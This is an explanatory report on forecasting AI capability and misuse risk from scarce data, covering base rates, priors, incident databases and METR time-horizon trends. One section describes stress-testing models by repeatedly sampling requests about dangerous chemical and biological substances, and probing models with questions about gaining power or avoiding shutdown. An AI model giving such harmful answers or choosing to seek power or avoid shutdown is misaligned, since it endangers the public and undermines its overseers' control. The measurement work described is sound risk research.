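# Forecasting AI capability and misuse risk when data are scarce

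## The forecasting problem and the kinds of missing data

AI forecasting is the prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and what the consequences will be. Governments and AI companies mostly want two kinds of prediction. A *capability forecast* states what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. An estimate of *misuse risk* gives the expected harm, or the chance of a specified harm, from people who use AI to do damage, for instance by breaking into computers or making weapons. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models requires companies that sign it to model such risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define this phrase and that specialists do not agree on a definition.

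Forecasting AI misuse is hard partly because there are few comparable cases. Someone who forecasts car accidents has decades of data, and drivers and roads change slowly. AI systems that can help a criminal break into a company have existed for only a few years, and developers replace them within months.

Suppose that in December 2026 a team at an insurer or a ministry has to forecast the yearly loss that AI-assisted ransomware will be causing small firms in June 2028. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. This forecast is easier than most about AI misuse because the crime is common, the victims lose money rather than something harder to count, and the date is only eighteen months away.

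The team still has to define some terms before it can start. "Small firm" is easy to define, because the team can borrow the limits in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which bases one of its models on firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. "AI-assisted" is much harder. According to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 84% of the ransomware victims in a 2026 survey by the security firm Semperis faced attackers who used AI. If that is right, most ransomware is already AI-assisted, and the question is nearly the same as asking about all ransomware. But a gang that used a chatbot to tidy up its ransom note would have attacked anyway. A stricter reading counts only the loss that would not have occurred without AI. This requires the team to estimate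 *uplift*, the change in an attacker's reach, speed or chance of success that comes from using AI. The two readings could easily give answers that differ tenfold, so nobody can check the forecast unless the team says which one it used.

### Capability, use and harm

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages that people often treat as one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The stages are when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when its effects on society become measurable. For misuse, the corresponding forecasting targets are what AI can do, how widely attackers use it, and what harm results.

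The ransomware question involves capability, use and harm. On capability, the team would ask whether some AI system will be able to enter a typical small firm's network, find the valuable files and lock them without human help. A common measure of this capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. At the 50% rate, a system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. On use, the team would ask how many gangs run such a system, which depends on its price and on how well the developer's safeguards keep criminals out. Harm depends on capability and use, and also on how many firms keep backups, how fast they repair known flaws and how often they pay ransoms.

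Forecasts of these three things can differ without any of them being wrong. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. The lag between the stages is also hard to estimate from history. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Serious harm could also come before wide use, since a single competent gang with early access could do a great deal of damage.

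A high score on a test of hacking skill is a poor substitute for an estimate of losses. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk that lead to harm only through particular attackers and victims. The scores can still serve as *key risk indicators*, measurable quantities that provide indirect evidence for a number in a risk model. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) this way. One of them, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles. Neither tests whether an AI system can persuade an employee to open a malicious attachment, which is how many real attacks begin.

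### Four kinds of missing data

The team does have records. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.877 billion in losses from all online crime in 2025, of which ransomware made up a little over $32 million. Chainalysis, an analysis firm that Murray and colleagues cite, put ransom payments for 2023 at more than $1 billion. The two ransomware figures cover different years and victims, which explains part of the gap. Unreported attacks probably explain much of the rest.

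AI's share is even less clear. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first in nearly 25 years to have a section on AI, and it linked AI to about 2% of complaints, mostly various kinds of fraud, compared with the 84% from the Semperis survey. The two sources cover different populations, and their guesses about AI's role also differ in quality, since a victim sees locked files and a demand for money but seldom the tools behind them. Public databases of software flaws are little help because, as Jackson and colleagues note, they typically leave out AI's part in an incident even where other sources confirm it.

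Better reporting would mend much of this. Four other shortages would remain, and they need different remedies.

**Few observations.** AI capability advances one model generation at a time, so any one test yields few data points. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60% later that year. Three such points fit both a curve that keeps steepening and one that is about to flatten, and the two diverge where the forecast begins. Waiting for more points is of limited help because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then solve nearly every task, and the score no longer tracks progress. A harder test replaces the old one, and the series starts again.

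The shortage of data also makes it hard to measure forecasters' *calibration*, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and hardly any forecasts on the larger questions about AI have come due.

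**No events.** In one of the attacks that Murray and colleagues model, a state's hackers cut power to about a million customers of a large American electricity company. No one has done this, though parts of the attack have precedents, such as earlier break-ins at energy companies and earlier sabotage software. A forecaster would normally start from a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened in a *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Here the base rate is zero, which is plainly the wrong forecast. The lack of past attacks does limit how frequent they can be, but the limit is usually high. If such attacks came once in thirty years on average, there would still be about an even chance of seeing none in twenty years.

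**A changing process.** Records of ransomware attacks on small firms are plentiful, but the conditions that produced them are going away. To estimate what attackers achieve without AI, Murray and colleagues drew mostly on records from the preceding two or three years, before criminals had taken up AI widely. Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026) reports that posts about AI on criminal forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026, according to a count by Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware. Halcyon has a commercial interest in the threat, and forum posts are not attacks, but the increase is still sharp for a single quarter. More cases from 2023 would describe that year more precisely, but would not show how conditions have changed since.

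Data on attacks without AI are also becoming harder to collect. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, nobody will be able to observe what they would have managed without it. Researchers may then have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited participants.

Some of the change comes from people's reactions. *Feedback* is any effect of AI, or of a forecast about AI, that alters the trend being forecast. If an insurer publishes an alarming forecast of losses for June 2028 and small firms respond by rushing to buy backup systems, losses may be lower than forecast.

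**Events nobody has listed.** In the Semperis survey, 44% of respondents said that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. An analyst listing ransomware routes in 2020 probably would not have included this one, since few firms had such systems to exploit. A list for 2028 may have similar gaps that we cannot name now. Murray and colleagues admit that their method does not cover such cases. It is also hard to apply to attacks that people can imagine but that do not yet occur, such as a teenager using downloaded tools to attack a uranium-processing plant. The numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero, so the modeller has no baseline to scale up and must choose new values.

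### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and the unlisted

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, from a form of uncertainty in which people can list the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. Roulette involves risk in this sense, and life insurance comes close. Safety engineers use "risk" more loosely, for the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and "misuse risk" follows their usage. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the most advanced AI presents a harder problem than Knight's, because the outcomes themselves cannot all be listed.

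They compare forecasting AI risk with testing a new drug. A regulator may worry that the drug damages the liver. Doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how it harms the patient. They don't know how often this drug causes it, but a trial can measure that. With AI, the regulator may not know which kinds of harm to look for.

A simple model from insurance, which the same authors use, makes the difference exact. Let N be the number of harmful events in a year and Z₁, Z₂ and so on the loss from each. The year's total loss is

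X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

If events arrive independently at a steady rate, and the size of each loss does not depend on the number of events, the expected total loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. With invented numbers, 2,000 successful attacks a year at an average loss of $150,000 give an expected total of $300 million a year. The team faces risk when past cases establish both the rate and the spread of losses. It faces Knightian uncertainty when it knows what an attack looks like but has no sound basis for estimating the 2028 rate. If nobody has thought of the event, the team cannot write down Z.

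Adding a line called "something else" and giving it, say, 5% doesn't solve the problem. It makes the probabilities add up to one, as the theory requires, but the team had to forecast the loss, and the new line has no loss attached.

A second way out comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a person's degree of belief. People can state a degree of belief about anything they can describe, so on this view Knight's category is empty. The view has some merit, and it underlies *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from people who know the subject. But the resulting numbers measure opinion, and there is little evidence on how well calibrated those opinions are. The argument also doesn't cover events that no expert has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose that people write out catastrophes in detail before anyone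 estimates their likelihood, so that the estimates cover at least some events that would otherwise have been missed.

The ransomware question sits mostly between risk and Knightian uncertainty, with an unlisted remainder of unknown size.

### Two traditions

Long before AI, planners and engineers had to reason about events with little or no record, and they did so in two quite different ways.

*Strategic foresight* is the practice of preparing for several plausible futures, mostly through qualitative *scenarios*, which are coherent accounts of how events could unfold, with or without probabilities. Most histories begin with Herman Kahn, who worked on military problems at RAND in the 1950s and described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. Gaston Berger was developing similar methods in France at the same time. Pierre Wack brought the technique into business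 at Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. The 1973 oil shock upset the plans of companies that had extrapolated current trends in a straight line, and many large firms adopted scenarios afterwards.

Foresight aims to produce a plan that works in more than one future. An insurer might prepare both for a 2028 in which AI developers keep criminals away from their best systems and for one in which criminals can download equivalent systems for free. The method requires people who know the field and a set of forces whose outcomes are uncertain. It needs very little data, which is its main appeal here. But it usually doesn't give a probability for either future, so the insurer can't set a premium from the scenarios alone.

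*Probabilistic risk assessment* comes from engineering, especially nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and follows the branches forward as each safety system works or fails. Engineers could not estimate the risk by counting reactor disasters, but they could study pumps, valves and operators, put a probability on each failure and combine them. A *quantitative risk model* applies the same method to AI misuse by breaking a path to harm into parts, putting numbers on them and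 combining them into a probability or a loss.

The method is meant to produce a figure that a decision-maker can compare with the price of a safeguard or with a legal limit. To get that figure, the modeller first needs a list of the ways in which things can go wrong, then a number for every part, from tests, past incidents or expert judgement, and some idea of which failures tend to occur together. Engineers can draw up a fairly complete list for a reactor because they designed its components. Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor assumption that the same can be done for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings, at least without substantial changes to the method.

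Each tradition depends on the other more than its origins suggest. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful they are. Without scenarios, people tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure, and they can't use scenarios alone to weigh trade-offs. Each of the paper's scenarios traces a chain of causes from a source of danger to a harm, so they are narrower than Kahn's, which describe a whole future.

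A *conditional forecast*, a probability given that another stated event happens, can connect the wide kind of scenario to the narrow one. The team could estimate the June 2028 loss once assuming that developers' safeguards hold and once assuming that they fail. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this form because officials who are given only a 20% chance of some event learn little about whether anything they do would change that chance.

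## Estimating a rate from few or no past events

Any probability in a scenario has to start from some rate, but many AI-enabled attacks have no past cases. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. Doctors face it when a new drug has caused no serious reactions so far, as do airlines that have never had a fatal crash.

Suppose an attack has been possible for ten years and nobody has carried it out. Assume for now that each year has the same unknown chance p of an attack, regardless of earlier years. Three standard calculations for next year give 30%, 8.3% and 4.5%.

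The 30% comes from the *rule of three*. After n trials without an event, 3/n is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p, the probability of an event in each trial. The exact bound is the value of p at which ten years without an event would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives 26%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommend the exact formula for small medical trials because it also works for confidence levels other than 95%. Both figures are upper bounds, so an insurer that set premiums by either one would be treating a near-worst case as a forecast.

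Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, adds two imaginary trials to the record, one with an event and one without. If ten trials have produced no events, the forecast probability of an event in the next trial is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior for yes/no data adds half an event and half a non-event, which gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

The imaginary trials stand for a *prior*, which is what the forecaster believes about p before looking at the record. Laplace's prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Ten clean years all but rule out the values near 1, and most of the remaining weight lies close to 0. In general, a prior worth *a* imaginary events and *b* imaginary non-events gives

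estimate = a / (a + b + n)

after n real trials with no events. The real record appears only in the denominator. The whole numerator comes from the prior, and a forecaster who chooses a smaller *a* can push the answer as close to zero as they like. For ten clean trials, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that the upper 95% limit runs from almost zero to 23.8% across priors that statisticians call "noninformative".

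Ten years without an event can't settle the disagreement, because they would occur 42% of the time if the annual probability were 8.3%, 63% if it were 4.5% and 90% if it were 1%.

Using the upper bound to be on the safe side can make a danger look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she was ill depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and so far it had given none. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate puts the chance of illness below 2%, while a prior based on medical advice puts it at about 5%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all available knowledge in the prior and carrying the full range of uncertainty through later calculations.

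The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on how the forecaster divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. If the decade counts as one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%. Their corrected formula puts the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, at 1/(1 + t/T). After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next year is therefore 1/11, or 9.1%. They warn that the formula still overestimates the chance of an event when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

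### How the reference class moves the answer

A forecaster might ask whether, in 2027, attackers using AI will carry out the blackout attack from the previous section, which would cut off about a million customers. There are several ways to count the past occasions on which no such attack happened.

A forecaster could count only the years in which attackers have had capable chatbots, say the four from 2023 to 2026. Laplace's rule then gives 1/6, or 17%. If the forecaster instead counts attacks of this kind with or without AI, and assumes they have been feasible for twenty years, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%.

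Or the forecaster could count AI-assisted cyber incidents instead of years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12,000 of them. If none of those caused such a blackout and 2027 brings another 12,000, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that at least one will. The size of the record hardly matters, because under this rule any record without an event has about an even chance of lasting as long again.

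Switching to the Jeffreys prior cuts each answer by a little under half, while switching between classes can change the answer as much as elevenfold. None of the classes is clearly right. The four-year record involves the right kind of attacker but is so short that most of the 17% comes from the imaginary event. The twenty-year record comes mostly from a time when attackers had no such help. Most of the 12,000 incidents presumably had no chance of causing a blackout, so it makes little sense to treat each as an attempt, and I would put almost no weight on the 50%.

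### Semi-informative priors

Another reason the 17% looks too high is that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of an event in the first year, before there is any record. Tom Davidson's *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* illustrates how odd this is with two examples. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, just after a second country acquired nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower, would collapse in its first year.

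His remedy is to choose a sensible first-year figure from reference classes and then let the clean record lower it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, had developed the method for the funder Open Philanthropy to forecast artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He defines this as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The method has four inputs:

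- the start date, from which failures begin to count
- the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year
- the first-trial probability, written 1/N
- the number of imaginary successes, v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. With v = 1, a traveller who initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 would now put it at 1/12, which is also Laplace's answer. One who started at 1/50 would now be at 1/60, a much smaller change.

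For AGI, Davidson starts the count in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI. Laplace's rule would then give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. To better estimate the chance of success in the first year, he looks at several reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggest 1/3000 to 1/50. Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, and he considers this class the best documented but the least relevant. He settles on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. After 64 years of failure, the annual chance falls only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

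The estimated probability by 2036 is higher when trials are defined by effort instead of time. It is 8% if each 1% increase in total research work counts as a trial, and about 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counts as one. Both inputs were growing fast, so many trials would occur by 2036. Davidson's weighted average is 8% by 2036, with plausible choices giving 1% to 18%. His average for 2100 is 20%.

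A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. This objection is fair if one takes the trials literally. But with v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, which people can debate without believing in trials.

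The model also assumes that the chance per trial never changes, although nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tried versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of about two of the simple model's.

The method also ignores how close AI systems are to the goal, a more serious weakness that Davidson acknowledges. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term forecasts too high. By the end of 2026, it makes them too low. The calendar-year version treats the six years since 2020 as six more failures and lowers the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, even though AI has improved enormously. The method is now a poor choice for most AGI forecasts, because there is so much direct evidence of progress. It is better suited to forecasting an attack that has never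 happened, because near misses are harder to observe.

### What the incident databases count

Forecasters could rely less on priors if they had good records of harm from AI. The main public collections, which are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and a repository called AIAAIC, all rely heavily on news coverage. By October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites yearly totals from Stanford's AI Index of 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and calls them severe underestimates. Companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents, and the law requires them to report only very serious cases.

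Recorded AI incidents are growing by more than 50% a year. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm, so a rise in any of these could contribute to the growth. Press attention may rise as AI spreads, then fall as failures become routine, leaving more incidents unreported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that this under-reporting is probably much the larger of the two effects.

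The gaps are also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The databases capture sudden and shocking events more easily than slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the three collections, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm that rarely produces a reportable event.

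An estimated rate can also depend on whether an analyst counts database entries or the cases they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. The twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from a few entries that summarised many cases. Counting entries gives a sixfold rise and counting cases gives a rise of at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure measures how the danger changed.

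Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI concluded that there is too little data on harm directly linked to AI to test risk models properly. Estimating a rate of misuse requires a count of harms, a count of attempts, and evidence that AI made a difference. Incident databases offer a partial count of harms and little else. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, they mostly hold high-level descriptions, which seldom show what the AI system contributed. SaferAI therefore took most of its numbers from expert judgement. It makes an exception for biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

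New laws will produce better incident records, though perhaps not public ones. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require publication either.

A count of zero is weaker evidence when some events go unrecorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before applying the rule of three. If a database catches half of all attacks, ten years with no recorded attacks tell us only as much as five such years with complete records, and the upper bound doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 attacks a year. A blackout affecting a million people would certainly make the news, but the coverage might not mention that the attackers used AI.

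### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Forecasters can learn far more from a record with no events when the record comes from testing an AI model. If a company tests a model with 1,000 requests and gets no harmful answers, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests produce one. If users then send 100,000 such requests, the model could still give up to about 300 harmful answers. Assuming that the worst answer in the test is the worst possible is an error that writers on risk call the Lucretius problem.

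Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each request comes to producing a harmful answer, which a count of failures leaves out. A language model's output is partly random, so a request it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sending the same request many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

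Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The forecast uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a nearly straight line at the high end:

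log(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecaster fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, and converts the score at that point back into a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. No test request came close to succeeding regularly, yet the forecast implies that someone who repeats the worst request in 100,000 a hundred times will probably get a harmful answer.

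To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for much larger sets. Their method fits a line to the highest test results, while the baseline fits a log-normal curve to all of them. The table shows the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

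| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50, but the typical forecast did better: 72% of forecasts of the highest probability fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. With 900 test requests and 90,000 later ones, 86% fell within a factor of ten. The method gave too low a figure, and so false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

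The method also worked on a milder problem. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has since applied extreme value theory to 7,725 requests, using 30% of them to forecast the risk from the rest.

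These results depend on later requests being of the same kind as the test requests. Real attackers reword requests that fail, and the experiments didn't include this. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while popular models receive billions a day. The method also covers only behaviours that someone has named in advance. It estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer, so a misuse forecast still has to estimate what people would do with that answer.

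### When to stop using an old rate

Every method so far assumes that the future will resemble the past in some stable way. Davidson's rule for choosing a start date can also test that assumption. He starts counting at the point before which failures reveal very little about the chance of later success. If doubling the length of the old record, still with no events, wouldn't lower the forecast for next year, the old rate no longer applies.

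When events are common, the forecaster can check this against data. Mengesha and colleagues compare harm per unit of exposure between two periods, and draw a conclusion only if the change is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose ransomware used to hit 20 in every 10,000 small firms a year, and last year it hit 35 in a sample of 10,000. If the old rate still held, a count of 35 or higher would occur by chance less than once in a hundred years. Unless firms have become more willing to report attacks, the forecaster should stop using the old rate.

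When events are rare, counting them can't show that their rate has risen in time to act on it. If the old rate was one attack in ten years, there would be about a 10% chance of an attack next year even if the rate had not changed, so a single attack would be weak evidence of an increase. The forecaster has to estimate the new rate from what else has changed, such as whether AI now does work that used to require a skilled team.

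For the blackout, that could mean dropping the sixteen years without one before 2023 and keeping only the last four. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate then rises from 4.5% to 17%. With a first-year chance of 1/50, it rises only from 1/70 to 1/54. But the reason for dropping the old years is that the attack has become easier, so the 1/50 has to rise too, and with only four years of data, the estimate will depend almost entirely on the new figure.

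## Extrapolating a trend in AI capability

To estimate a new rate for an attack that AI is making easier, a forecaster has to estimate how much more AI will be able to do by the target date. Forecasters usually measure AI systems released over several years, fit a line to the results and extend it. The ransomware team has to extend the line eighteen months ahead, to June 2028.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. METR tracks the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

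### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

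METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success becomes less common as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the logarithm of task length:

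p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply around that point. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. No data support the 48-hour prediction, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

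The last step is a straight line through the logarithm of h against each model's release date:

log h = a + b × date

A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals of (log 2)/b. In the original study, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029. Extending the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 instead gave a date of about 2027.

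Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend's slope more than any single model's time horizon. If the test contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line shifts up without getting steeper.

### The faster trend since 2023

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR compared doubling times, in days, on the old and new sets:

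| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row uses old estimates for the earliest models in both columns. In the other rows, the two columns cover mostly the same models, but the new tasks make progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The slope therefore depends more on the choice of tasks than the original argument suggested.

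The series has had no new entries for months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts results, had its last logged update on 8 May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in the data file behind that page as of October:

| Model | 50% horizon, hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
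| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR's fit to models released since 2023 now gives a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months.

### Extending the line to June 2028

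If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

h₀ × 2^(m/d).

Suppose the best available model has a horizon of 20 hours in December 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon eighteen months later is 20 × 2^(18/7), or 119 hours, which is about three working weeks. With a four-month doubling time it is 20 × 2^(18/4), or 453 hours, nearly three working months.

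The 20-hour starting point is an assumption, and it is probably low. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, and extrapolating from its 17.4 hours at METR's current rate gives about 60 hours by December. Starting from 60 hours instead of 20 triples both forecasts.

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates by a fixed amount. If the true horizon is three times the assumed one, AI reaches any given level about six months sooner than forecast at the fast rate and eleven months sooner at the slow rate. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The fast and slow forecasts differ by a factor of 3.8 after eighteen months and by a factor of more than 14 after three years.

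The team cares more about whether AI can break into a small firm than about the horizon itself. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled person 40 hours (an invented figure). With β at 0.6, a model with a 20-hour horizon would succeed 40% of the time. A horizon of 119 hours raises that to 66%, and 453 hours to 81%. The choice between the two growth rates matters much less here than it seemed to, because the success rate rises slowly as the horizon grows. It would matter more for a task that takes a person several months.

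### Why the recent horizons are so uncertain

To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. As models improve, METR runs out of tasks they can't do, and the upper end of its estimate becomes very uncertain. When Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, checked METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, it ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

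Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated in a progress report (METR, 2026).

The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a note METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry's rough correction lowers the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

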